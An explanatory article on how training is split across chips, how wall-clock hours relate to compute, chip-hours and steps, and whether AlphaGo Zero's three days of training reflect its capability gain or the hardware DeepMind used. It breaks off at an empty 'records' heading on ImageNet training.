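# Wall-clock training time and hardware parallelism

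## How training is divided among chips

Wall-clock training time is the real time that passes between the start and end of a training run, the process in which computers adjust an AI model until it performs well at some task. Hardware parallelism is the use of many processors at once for the same run. Large models train on hundreds or thousands of processors, and the number of processors strongly affects how long the run takes. Accounts of AI progress often give training time as a measure of speed. For instance, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman strength in three days of training in 2017. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing how developers split up the work of training, which parts are hard to split, and how hours relate to the other quantities that describe a run.

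The chips used for training are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or processors built for the purpose, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

### The training loop

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters, and sometimes trillions. Training finds good values for them by repeating a cycle that Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training language models on clusters of GPUs, divides into three parts. In the forward pass, the model takes in examples and produces outputs. A language model's outputs are predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in a text. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the model from the errors in those outputs to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change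 in each parameter would affect the error. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust all the parameters slightly. Each such update is called an optimizer step, and the examples used for it are called a batch.

Developers of language models usually count batch size in tokens, and recent models typically use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens, according to Hugging Face. Meta's Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or roughly 350,000 steps. DeepSeek trained on ten times as much text, 14 trillion tokens, but took only about 233,000 steps because its batches held about 60 million tokens.

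### Splitting the batch

In the simplest form of data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the model and receives its own share of the batch. The chips run the forward pass without exchanging data. During the backward pass, they sum their gradients over the network. Lockwood explains in notes on supercomputer design for AI that no chip starts the update until the sum is complete. Every chip then applies the same update, so the copies are identical when the next step begins. Because the gradient for a batch is an average over its examples, the result is the same, apart from rounding, whether one chip processes the whole batch or a thousand chips each process a thousandth of it.

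A chip without enough memory for a whole batch can process it in pieces, add up the gradients, and update the parameters only after the last piece. This is called gradient accumulation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) presents it as the natural choice for a laboratory with few GPUs and plenty of time, since each GPU does in sequence the work that several would otherwise do at once.

### Splitting the model

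Keeping a full copy of the model on each chip stops being practical once the model outgrows the chip's memory. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of a textbook by Google DeepMind researchers, puts the limit at about 9 billion parameters for a TPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. This assumes ten bytes for each parameter and the optimizer's records of it, and leaves no room for the calculation itself. One remedy keeps data parallelism but spreads the parameters over the chips, which fetch each layer from one another just before they need it. The other is model parallelism, in which different chips do the arithmetic for different parts of the model.

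Model parallelism comes in several kinds. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip multiplies part of a large matrix, and the chips combine their partial results many times in every training step. Pipeline parallelism gives the first few layers to one group of chips, the next few to another, and so on, and each group passes data to the next. Some models contain many alternative blocks, called "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips.

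A pipeline has an obvious weakness, which is that the later layers have nothing to do until the earlier ones have finished. Developers therefore cut the batch into small pieces and feed them in one behind another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, give the share of time that chips spend idle in a simple pipeline as

idle share = (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + pieces)

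With four stages and the whole batch processed in one piece, the chips are idle 75% of the time. Splitting the batch into sixteen pieces reduces this to about 16%. Better schedules can remove nearly all of the idle time, but they use more memory.

Large runs combine these methods. In an example from *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026), 32 GPUs hold two copies of a model. Each copy has four pipeline stages, and four GPUs share the work of each stage (2 × 4 × 4 = 32). In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), Fan, Narayanan and colleagues show that five common schemes are special cases of one framework when applied to the matrix multiplications that use most of a language model's parameters. In this framework, the developer chooses how to divide the parameters and how to divide the data that passes through them.

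### Why steps follow one another

All these methods divide the work within a step. The steps themselves run one after another, because a gradient describes the effect of changing the parameters from their current values. After each update, the next gradient has to start from the new values. A chip that started step 501 before step 500 had finished would compute its gradient from parameters that were about to change.

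Some systems train asynchronously, meaning that their chips do not wait for one another and use slightly outdated parameters. Lockwood notes that developers must then take extra care that the model still converges on a good solution. Ordinary synchronous training must follow a strict order of computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore treat the number of layers and the number of optimizer steps as the inherently serial dimensions of training, and batch size and layer width as the dimensions that developers can split across more chips.

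### Hours, chips, compute and steps

Four quantities describe the size of a run, and people easily confuse them. Wall-clock time is what the clock shows. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each is in use. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The number of steps is the count of parameter updates. Simple identities connect them:

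- wall-clock time = number of steps × average step time
- chip-hours = number of chips × hours in use
- training compute = wall-clock time × number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilization
- training compute = operations per example × batch size × number of steps

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's advertised peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI puts typical utilization at 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model and its data.

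One way to estimate training compute is to count the model's operations, which doesn't require knowing the number of chips or how long they ran. Epoch AI applies this method to an early Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token and the backward pass about twice as many, so training took roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total.

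Hardware-based estimates of training compute include hours, but always multiplied by the number of chips. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* uses this relationship to plan a run the size of Llama 3 70B, which needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 18,823 TPUs, each running at half its peak of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would take about 17 days. With half as many TPUs at the same utilization, it would take about 34 days.

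Suppose a training run takes 100,000 steps of 2 seconds each on 1,000 chips. It lasts 200,000 seconds, or 55.6 hours, and uses about 55,600 chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, the training compute is 8 × 10²² FLOP.

If the number of chips doubles and the work divides perfectly, each chip handles half as much of every batch, a step takes 1 second, and the run ends after 27.8 hours. The run still takes 100,000 steps, on the same batches in the same order. It still uses 55,600 chip-hours and 8 × 10²² FLOP, and it produces the same model apart from rounding differences. A single chip with enough memory would need 55,600 hours, a little over six years.

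Records of real runs roughly fit the identities. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of 50,863 steps at 0.70 seconds each on 80 GPUs, which works out at 9.9 hours and 790 GPU-hours. The number of GPUs was constant in that run but varied in the main training phase of the language model EngGPT2, which used about 235,000 GPU-hours over some 23 days on at most 512 GPUs (*EngGPT2*, 2026). Multiplying the maximum number of GPUs by the elapsed time would give about 283,000 GPU-hours, a fifth too many. A later phase took 7 days on 64 GPUs and used about 12,000 GPU-hours. It lasted nearly a third as long as the main phase but did about a twentieth of the work, if GPU-hours are a fair measure of work.

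GPU-days are a fair way to compare amounts of computation only when the chips and their utilization are similar. Epoch AI points out that 20 GPU-days today involve far more arithmetic than they did ten years ago.

### Total work and critical path

Computer scientists describe a parallel computation by its total work and its critical path. The total work is the time a single processor would need for all the operations. The critical path is the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. With N processors, the computation takes at least as long as the total work divided by N, and at least as long as the critical path, however large N is.

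In training, the critical path runs forward through the layers, back through them again, through the combining of gradients and the update, and on into the next step, until the last step is done. Its length in time is the serial floor, the shortest wall-clock time that a given training method allows with unlimited chips. Suppose that in the example above no number of chips could bring a step below 0.1 seconds. The 100,000 steps would then take at least 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. Even with perfect division of the work, 20,000 chips would be enough to reach that floor, and any beyond them could contribute nothing. (How short a real step can be depends largely on the time chips spend exchanging data.)

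### Amdahl's law

The gains from adding chips usually shrink long before training time reaches its minimum. The classic account comes from the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), who was arguing against the idea that the future lay in machines with many processors. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in the programs of his day did "data management housekeeping" that had to run in sequence. He thought a specialized machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit any parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

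Amdahl's paper contained no equations. The formula that now bears his name appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. If a fraction s of the original running time is serial, and N times as many processors share the rest, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

where speedup is the old wall-clock time divided by the new. As N grows, the second term vanishes and the speedup approaches 1/s. A program with a serial share of 1% runs about 91 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one, and no machine can make it run more than 100 times faster.

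The formula also works when the baseline already has many chips. Scaling efficiency is the speedup divided by the factor by which the number of chips grew. If 0.1 seconds of each 2-second step in the example does not shrink as chips are added, s is 5% and the results are as follows.

| Chips | Step time | Wall-clock time | Speedup | Scaling efficiency | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.00 s | 55.6 h | 1 | 100% | 55,600 |
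| 2,000 | 1.05 s | 29.2 h | 1.9 | 95% | 58,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 s | 8.1 h | 6.9 | 69% | 80,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 s | 3.3 h | 16.8 | 17% | 330,600 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 s | 2.8 h | 20 | – | – |

The first doubling is almost ideal because it saves nearly half the time and uses only 5% more chip-hours. Going from 10,000 chips to 100,000 saves less than five hours and quadruples the chip-hours. The training compute is the same in every row because the chips spend the additional chip-hours waiting.

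### Strong and weak scaling

Gustafson wrote his paper because results at Sandia National Laboratories seemed to break Amdahl's law. Three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8% had run 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on a machine with 1,024 processors, while the law would limit their speedups to between about 110 and 200. The speedups were higher because the Sandia researchers had enlarged the problems along with the machine. The serial part of a simulation stays about the same size when the simulation grows, so its share of the total work shrinks. Gustafson thought people normally used bigger computers this way, and wrote that in practice it is more realistic to assume that "run time, not problem size, is constant".

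The standard terms for his distinction are strong scaling, which means adding chips to a fixed job, and weak scaling, which means adding chips while the job grows in proportion. With perfect weak scaling, a developer with twice the chips can do twice as much work in the same time. Only strong scaling shortens a fixed run, so strong-scaling figures are the relevant ones for judging how far hardware determines training time.

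Those figures are high for recent language models, though a little lower than the weak-scaling ones. *Apertus* (2025) reports a strong-scaling efficiency of 80% for the open model Apertus at 4,096 GPUs, with the batch fixed at 16.8 million tokens. Compared with the smallest system tested, which had 32 GPUs, 128 times as many chips made the work go about 102 times faster. Fan and colleagues, at NVIDIA, doubled the GPUs from 6,144 to 12,288 on a fixed batch and measured an efficiency of 91.7%, a speedup of 1.83. At that efficiency, doubling the chips would cut the example's 55.6-hour run to 30.3 hours instead of the ideal 27.8. When Fan and colleagues tripled the GPUs from 4,096 and increased the work in proportion, efficiency was 98.2%.

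*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* uses "strong scaling" more broadly, for any rise in throughput (the amount of data processed per second) proportional to the number of chips, even if the rise comes from a larger batch. Training also differs from Gustafson's simulations in that weak scaling of each step can shorten the whole run. If a developer doubles both the chips and the batch size, each step takes as long as before, but a run on a fixed amount of data needs only half as many steps and finishes in half the time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* lists larger batches and finer splitting of the model as the two ways more GPUs can shorten training, and adds that both have drawbacks. The drawback of larger batches is that, past a certain size, the additional examples do little to improve each step.

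## The argument that training hours do not belong to the capability gain

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training soon became evidence in a dispute about how fast AI could improve. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, a scenario known as "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that the new program supported his side.

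Most of Yudkowsky's case did not concern training hours. As he understood Hanson's view, capable AI would need a lot of accumulated domain knowledge and specialized parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, had a simpler design than its predecessors, came from one laboratory and was the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky also highlighted the "sheer speed of capability gain" and gave two figures for it.

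The first figure was training time. The program became superhuman at Go after three days of self-play, while people had needed centuries to learn the game. Yudkowsky imagined Hanson's side replying that the real world contains facts no AI could learn quickly. He answered that "humans take centuries to do 3 days of AI learning" even with all the information they need.

The second figure was calendar time. Within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. This figure describes the pace of research, which the length of the final training run hardly affects. Halving AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run would have shortened the two years by a day and a half.

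DeepMind presented the result in similar terms. Its announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), said that the program had accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in just a few days. The scientific paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), reported that AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. AlphaGo Lee was the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

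In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) found that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play, starting in 1987 at the latest and ending in 2017. The early dates are based on informed guesses, because the first programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings.

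The three days, the two years and the 30 years are compatible because they measure different things, and the argument against training hours concerns only the three days. AlphaGo Zero's run covered an even wider range of skill than Grace's 30 years, because it started from random moves. But the three days leave out the decades researchers had spent finding a method that worked, as well as failed and repeated runs, such as the preliminary one that DeepMind used to tune the program's search.

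### The hardware behind the three days

Yudkowsky's post gives AlphaGo Zero's hardware as four TPUs. The finished program did play its matches on a single machine with four TPUs, but training used far more hardware. Readers could easily confuse the two, because DeepMind's announcement included a chart of power consumption that listed AlphaGo Zero at four TPUs.

Three processes ran at the same time during training. In self-play, the best version so far played games against itself. In optimization, 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers updated the neural network using positions from recent games. In evaluation, each new version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a 2018 blog post, points out that the paper omits the number of machines that played the training games.

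The published game counts are enough for an estimate. Before each move, the program looked ahead by running 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. A machine doing one such search at a time would get through 648,000 moves in 72 hours. But AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in that time, so a single machine could not have managed even one move per game. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes an average of 211 moves per game. The calculation is then

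searches running at once = (4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds) / 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,600

The post then assumes that each search ran on a machine with four TPUs, which gives 6,380 TPUs in all. One TPU per search is more likely, judging by the speed of AlphaZero, the successor that DeepMind trained separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 16,000 Go positions per second on a four-TPU machine, or 4,000 per TPU. AlphaGo Zero's training searches ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, which is also 4,000 per second. AlphaZero's training searches matched the per-TPU speed in the other two games too, at 20,000 per second in chess and 10,000 in shogi.

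AlphaGo Zero probably used about 1,600 TPUs to play its training games, assuming an average of 211 moves per game. The program resigned games it was clearly losing, which would shorten the average. At 150 moves per game, the estimate falls to about 1,100 TPUs.

On the higher figure, three days of self-play comes to 13 TPU-years. The four TPUs in Yudkowsky's post would have needed about 3.3 years to play the same games.

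Go programmers noticed the missing hardware within two days of DeepMind's announcement. In *Zero performance*, a thread on a computer Go mailing list, Pascutto (2017) described rebuilding the larger network, which DeepMind had trained for 40 days on 29 million games, and timing it on a consumer graphics card. His card needed 9.3 seconds per move, so playing all those games would take it about 1,700 years. He had first guessed seven years because he assumed that DeepMind had used only the 64 GPUs mentioned in the paper. He asked the list to tell him that he had "missed a factor of 100 or more somewhere". The next day, after another member pointed to a report of thousands of TPUs, he accepted that this made more sense.

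The network in the three-day run had half as many layers. If it needed half as long per move, the same card would take roughly 150 years to play the 4.9 million games. Part of the difference between 150 years and three days comes from the card being slower than a TPU, and the rest comes from using only one card.

Humans in Yudkowsky's comparison also worked in parallel, since many people played Go at the same time during those centuries. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe human Go knowledge as the product of "millions of games played over thousands of years". AlphaGo Zero also played millions of games. If their phrase is even roughly right, the program has an enormous advantage in time but a much smaller one in the number of games played.

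### AlphaZero's hours

AlphaZero is easier to analyze because DeepMind published its self-play hardware. Self-play ran on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, and 64 second-generation TPUs updated the network. Silver and colleagues report how long AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go. The table converts each duration into time on a single self-play TPU.

| Game | Time to pass the earlier program | In TPU-years | Whole run | In TPU-years |
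|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours | 2.3 | 9 hours | 5.1 |
| Shogi | under 2 hours | under 1.1 | 12 hours | 6.8 |
| Go | 8 hours | 4.6 | 34 hours | 19.4 |

Within weeks, The Register's *Checkmate* reported a similar conversion, crediting the AI researcher and chess master Jose Camacho Collados with pointing out that AlphaZero's training amounted to roughly two years for one TPU. That figure corresponds to the four hours AlphaZero needed to pass Stockfish. The whole nine-hour chess run would have taken one TPU more than five years.

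The reported training time for Go changed between publications even though the number of self-play chips did not. A year after the first paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues again reported 700,000 training steps and 5,000 self-play TPUs in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, but with 16 TPUs updating the network instead of 64. The times for chess and shogi did not change. Training in Go now took 13 days instead of 34 hours, or 178 TPU-years of self-play instead of 19. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours and 74,000 steps, compared with 8 hours and 165,000 steps in the first paper, so it took almost four times as long but needed fewer than half as many steps.

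### The argument and its premises

AlphaZero could train on 21 million Go games in 34 hours because 5,000 TPUs were playing at once and the network could learn from all their games together, though other kinds of experience may not combine as easily. The individual games were not extraordinarily fast. If the self-play TPUs were always busy, the published figures imply that a game lasted about 150 moves and took about 30 seconds. At that rate, one TPU would have finished around 4,200 games in 34 hours. With 500 TPUs, the same 21 million games would have taken two weeks.

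According to this argument, training hours are not a property of the capability gain, because they depend on how many chips the developer used. A different developer could have trained the same program in more or fewer hours. If parallelism had no limits, anyone with enough money could make the training time as short as they liked.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, can serve as an example. It learned by having many versions of itself, called agents, play one another. bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that this stage lasted 14 days, with 16 TPUs for each agent, and that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. That is about 5,200 times faster than real time. Suppose that some later system needs ten times as much computation. On the same hardware, it would train for 140 days. On ten times as many chips it would train for 14 days, provided its work divided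 as well as AlphaStar's. The system would be equally capable either way. (The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind published later in 2019 trained for 44 days on 384 TPUs, according to The Register (2019).)

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) measures the size of a training run by its total compute, which it describes as the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, trained for five to six days on two GPUs. AlphaGo Zero's two runs lasted three days and 40 days, so one was shorter than AlexNet's and the other about seven times as long. OpenAI estimates that compute increased 300,000-fold between the two systems, and attributes the growth of the largest runs mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

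In this argument, a measure belongs to a capability gain, or is intrinsic to it, if it stays the same when the number of chips changes but the training method and the result do not. The method includes the model, the data, the batch size and the number of steps. In self-play it also includes the number of games and the amount of search before each move. The result is the level of measured performance, such as strength at Go. Two runs can have the same result even if their parameters differ slightly, as can happen even on the same hardware.

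With that definition, the argument has three premises:

1. To be a property of the capability gain, a measure has to be intrinsic in this sense.
2. Adding chips can bring a training run to the same result in less wall-clock time.
3. The possible reduction in time is large.

The conclusion is that training hours are not a property of the gain.

Strictly speaking, the first two premises are enough, because a run's hours are not intrinsic if adding chips shortens it at all. The third premise determines whether this matters. A person weighs about half a percent less at the equator than at the poles, but people still reasonably treat weight as a fact about the person. If no amount of extra hardware could shorten AlphaGo Zero's three days of training by more than an hour, it would be just as reasonable to treat the three days as a fact about learning Go by that method.

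Several other measures pass the test, including the number of steps, the number of training examples and the training compute. Chip-hours pass only approximately, because each chip spends more of its time waiting as more chips are added.

### Does compute do any better?

Someone who wants to keep using hours could object that the compute needed for a gain isn't fixed either, because better algorithms can reach the same performance with far less. For example, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares KataGo, an open-source Go program, with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's work. ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years.

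Wu made many changes. For instance, KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of its moves and played the others quickly, which produced more finished games for the same computation. It also learned to predict which player would own each point of the board at the end, so it learned more from each game than who won. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cites KataGo as showing how far changes to search, training and network architecture can cut AlphaZero's compute requirements, though it adds that the usefulness of these changes depends on the game.

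The objection is correct that no one can tell from a level of Go skill alone how much compute is needed to reach it. The amount also depends on the training method, which is why the definition holds the method fixed. But training hours depend on the method too, since a run that needs less computation finishes sooner on the same chips. Unlike compute, hours also vary with the number of chips, so they are less closely tied to the capability gain.

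Training hours can be a misleading measure of how efficiently a system learns. KataGo trained for 19 days and ELF OpenGo for 14, but KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the GPU time. It took longer only because Wu had so few GPUs.

The same objection is harder to answer when batch size changes. To use more chips, developers often increase the batch size, and beyond a certain point larger batches need more total examples to reach the same result. Compute then rises with the number of chips, so it seems to fail the test as hours do.

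Under the definition above, a larger batch is a change of method, so it does not count against compute as a measure. But if the batch size has to stay fixed, developers can only divide the existing batch more finely, which limits how far extra chips can shorten the run. Holding only the result fixed and letting the batch grow could reduce hours further, but compute would no longer be exactly constant. Compute would still be the better measure as long as it rose much less than the hours fell, which experiments can check.

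### The serial floor

The second objection is that, even under this definition, some number of hours belongs to the capability gain. Some parts of training have to happen one after another, so every method has a minimum training time, or serial floor. This floor passes the test because it does not change when a developer adds chips.

It is true that the serial floor is intrinsic for a given method on a given type of chip. But people rarely report that floor. The length of an actual run is only an upper bound on it. Treating three days as AlphaGo Zero's floor would require showing that more chips could not have shortened the run.

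The evidence suggests that AlphaGo Zero's optimizer steps could have run faster. Its training made 700,000 steps in 72 hours, an average of 0.37 seconds each. In the first AlphaZero paper, the Go run made the same number of steps in 34 hours, or 0.17 seconds each, with batches twice as large. DeepMind had switched from GPUs to TPUs for these steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of chips.

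The serial floor would also make AlphaGo Zero's learning look faster, because the floor is at most three days and probably less. Someone who thinks machine learning is quick compared with human learning could therefore cite the floor instead of the three days without weakening their case. The argument against hours implies that the three days partly measure DeepMind's hardware, whichever side of the debate cites them, but not that the gain was slow. Even if hours are not intrinsic to the gain, they can matter for other reasons, such as how much time people have to react to a new system.

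### What would support the other premises

The second premise needs evidence from runs that differ only in the number of chips. The runs have to use the same model, data and type of chip, and researchers have to test the resulting models in the same way. Otherwise a shorter run might have produced a worse model.

DeepMind's Go programs come close to such a comparison. AlphaZero used about three times as many self-play TPUs as AlphaGo Zero is estimated to have used, and trained for 34 hours instead of 72. It then won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. But DeepMind had also changed the method. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move instead of 1,600, did not use the board's symmetries to create extra training data, and always played with its latest network instead of first checking that it beat the previous best. Any of these changes could have affected how quickly it learned.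 The 13-day run in the later paper makes it even harder to attribute the shorter time to the additional chips.

To support the third premise, the runs have to cover a wide range of chip counts. If doubling the chips nearly halved the time, that would support the second premise but wouldn't show how long the pattern continues. Calculations like Pascutto's 1,700 years cover an enormous range, but they are extrapolations. Extrapolating from many chips to one, as he did, is fairly safe because a single chip with enough memory can do in sequence what many chips did at once. Extrapolating from a few chips to thousands is riskier because communication and the serial parts of the work take up more of the time as chips are added.

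How much the hardware must be reduced to undermine a claim about learning speed also depends on the claim. On the estimate above, one TPU would have needed about 13 years to play AlphaGo Zero's training games. That is about 1,600 times longer than three days, but still much shorter than the centuries in Yudkowsky's comparison. His general point that the program learned faster than human civilization therefore holds even with far less hardware, at least if the hardware is a TPU and not a consumer graphics card. But even a modest difference in the number of chips would undermine a claim, based on training hours, that one program learned twice as fast as another.

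## What counts as the same run: ImageNet training in an hour

The best data on training one network on different numbers of chips come from ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015. It learns from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. Its accuracy is the share of 50,000 other photographs that it labels correctly on its first guess. A standard run makes 90 passes, called epochs, through the training photographs. In 2017 such a run took 29 hours on eight GPUs. By 2023 the record for training the network was 11 seconds.

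Those two runs are the same run only in a loose sense. In the strict sense, two runs are the same if they do the same arithmetic, with the same batches, settings and number of steps, and differ only in how many chips share the work. In the loose sense, a developer may change the training method as long as the network reaches the same accuracy. The argument against training hours rests on the premise that, with the method fixed, more chips give the same result sooner. Only strict comparisons test that premise directly. Most of the record times are loose comparisons, because their developers enlarged the batch so that more chips could share the work.

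### Why developers changed the batch

The standard recipe for ResNet-50 used batches of 256 images. Eight GPUs could take 32 images each, but 256 GPUs would get only one each and would spend most of their time exchanging gradients. Figures in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) show the problem. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so its gradients take up 100 megabytes, and summing them over the network moves about twice that. A GPU needed 120 milliseconds for the backward pass on 32 images, long enough to move 200 megabytes at about 13 gigabits per second. With one image per GPU, the backward pass might take 4 milliseconds, and moving 200 megabytes in that time would require about 400 gigabits per second, but the servers had 50-gigabit network cards.

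Splitting a batch across more chips can also change the arithmetic unintentionally. ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network according to their mean and spread over the images that a chip processes together. With fewer images per chip, the mean and spread become noisier, and accuracy can suffer. Goyal and colleagues therefore kept 32 images on every GPU. Ying, Kumar and colleagues at Google went down to 16 images per processor core in *Image Classification at Supercomputer Scale* (2018), and pooled the statistics across small groups of cores to avoid losing accuracy.

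Moving a run from many chips to few is easier because of gradient accumulation. Goyal and colleagues used it to test their largest batches on a single eight-GPU server, and checked that the results were equivalent to those of distributed training.

### Facebook's one-hour run

Goyal and colleagues at Facebook wanted to use 256 GPUs without losing accuracy. They raised the batch size 32-fold, from 256 images to 8,192, and kept the 90 epochs. The run took one hour, compared with 29 hours for the baseline. That is 29 times faster on 32 times as many GPUs, a scaling efficiency of about 90%. Both runs used NVIDIA P100s, so faster chips did not contribute to the speedup.

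The larger batch cut the number of steps from about 450,000 to about 14,000. The average step took slightly longer, 0.26 seconds instead of 0.23, so the time saving came entirely from fewer steps. Training still used each photograph 90 times, so the training compute hardly changed.

With so few steps, each one has to move the parameters further. The learning rate, which multiplies the gradient in each update, controls how far they move. Goyal and colleagues set it by a linear scaling rule, multiplying the learning rate by k when the batch grew k-fold.

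A comparison of k small steps with one large step shows where the rule comes from. Let w₀ be the parameters at the start, r the learning rate, and gⱼ(w) the average gradient over small batch j when the parameters are w. After k small steps, the parameters are

wₖ = w₀ − r × [g₁(w₀) + g₂(w₁) + … + gₖ(wₖ₋₁)]

A single step on all k batches combined, with learning rate R, gives

w′ = w₀ − (R/k) × [g₁(w₀) + g₂(w₀) + … + gₖ(w₀)]

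The sums differ only in where the optimizer evaluates the gradients. Each small step uses the current parameters, while the large step uses the starting parameters for every batch. If the gradients barely change over k small steps, the sums are nearly equal, so the results nearly match when R = kr. For the Facebook run, k was 32, so the learning rate rose from 0.1 to 3.2.

The assumption fails early in training. The parameters start out random and change quickly, so a gradient computed at w₀ is a poor guide to the gradient a few steps later, and multiplying it by 32 times the usual learning rate sends the network off course. Goyal and colleagues therefore warmed up the learning rate, raising it a little at every step from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs. They also tried holding it at 0.1 for five epochs and then switching straight to 3.2, but the error rose sharply after the switch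 and the network never fully recovered.

| Batch size | Warmup | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 23.60% ± 0.12 |
| 8,192 | None | 24.84% ± 0.37 |
| 8,192 | Constant, then a jump | 25.88% ± 0.56 |
| 8,192 | Gradual | 23.74% ± 0.09 |

The figures are averages over five runs, with their standard deviations. With gradual warmup, the large-batch network's error rate was 0.14 percentage points higher than the baseline's. That is about 70 more mistakes in 50,000 photographs, roughly the size of the variation between runs. The scaling rule mattered even more than the warmup. When the researchers used the large batch but left the learning rate at 0.1, the error was 41.67%. When they multiplied the rate by the square root of 32, a rule with some theoretical support, it was 26.22%.

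The method stopped working at batch sizes slightly above 8,192 images. At 16,384 the error rose to 24.79%, and above 65,536 the training diverged, meaning the updates grew out of control. Networks trained with batches that were too large also did worse on the training photographs throughout the run. Goyal and colleagues concluded that large batches caused a problem with optimization, not with generalizing to new images. A training set about five times as large did little to raise the limit on batch size.

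### A separate learning rate for each layer

The next advance also concerned the learning rate. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) tried linear scaling and warmup on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Accuracy fell from about 58% with small batches to 53.1% with batches of 4,096 images and 44.8% with 8,192. Higher learning rates made training diverge.

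They traced the problem to differences between layers. An update can destabilize training when it is large relative to the parameters it changes. After one step of training a modified AlexNet, the first layer's parameters were about 6 times the size of their gradients, while in one of the last layers the ratio was 1,345. No single learning rate suits both layers. A rate of 6, for example, would produce an update about as large as the first layer's parameters but less than half a percent of the size of the later layer's.

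Their remedy, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS), gives each layer its own rate. Leaving out a term for weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, the formula is

rate for a layer = global rate × c × (size of the layer's parameters / size of its gradient)

where c is a small constant. Multiplying this rate by the gradient cancels the gradient's size, so each update changes every layer by the same fraction of its own size. With a global rate of 10 and c = 0.001, the fraction is 1%.

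With LARS, ResNet-50 reached 72.3% accuracy at a batch size of 32,768, compared with 73.0% at 256. Both figures are low because the researchers used few of the random crops and distortions that normally make training images more varied. They worked on one machine with eight GPUs, accumulating gradients for the biggest batches, so they didn't yet have the hardware to take full advantage of the method.

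*ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) soon applied that recipe on a supercomputer, training ResNet-50 in 20 minutes on 2,048 of Intel's Knights Landing processors with batches of 32,768. Accuracy was 75.4%, against 75.3% for the small-batch baseline, but dropped to 73.2% with batches of 65,536. The paper lists Facebook's recipe, which started from a higher baseline of 76.3%, at 72.4% and 66.0% for the same two batch sizes.

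### The records

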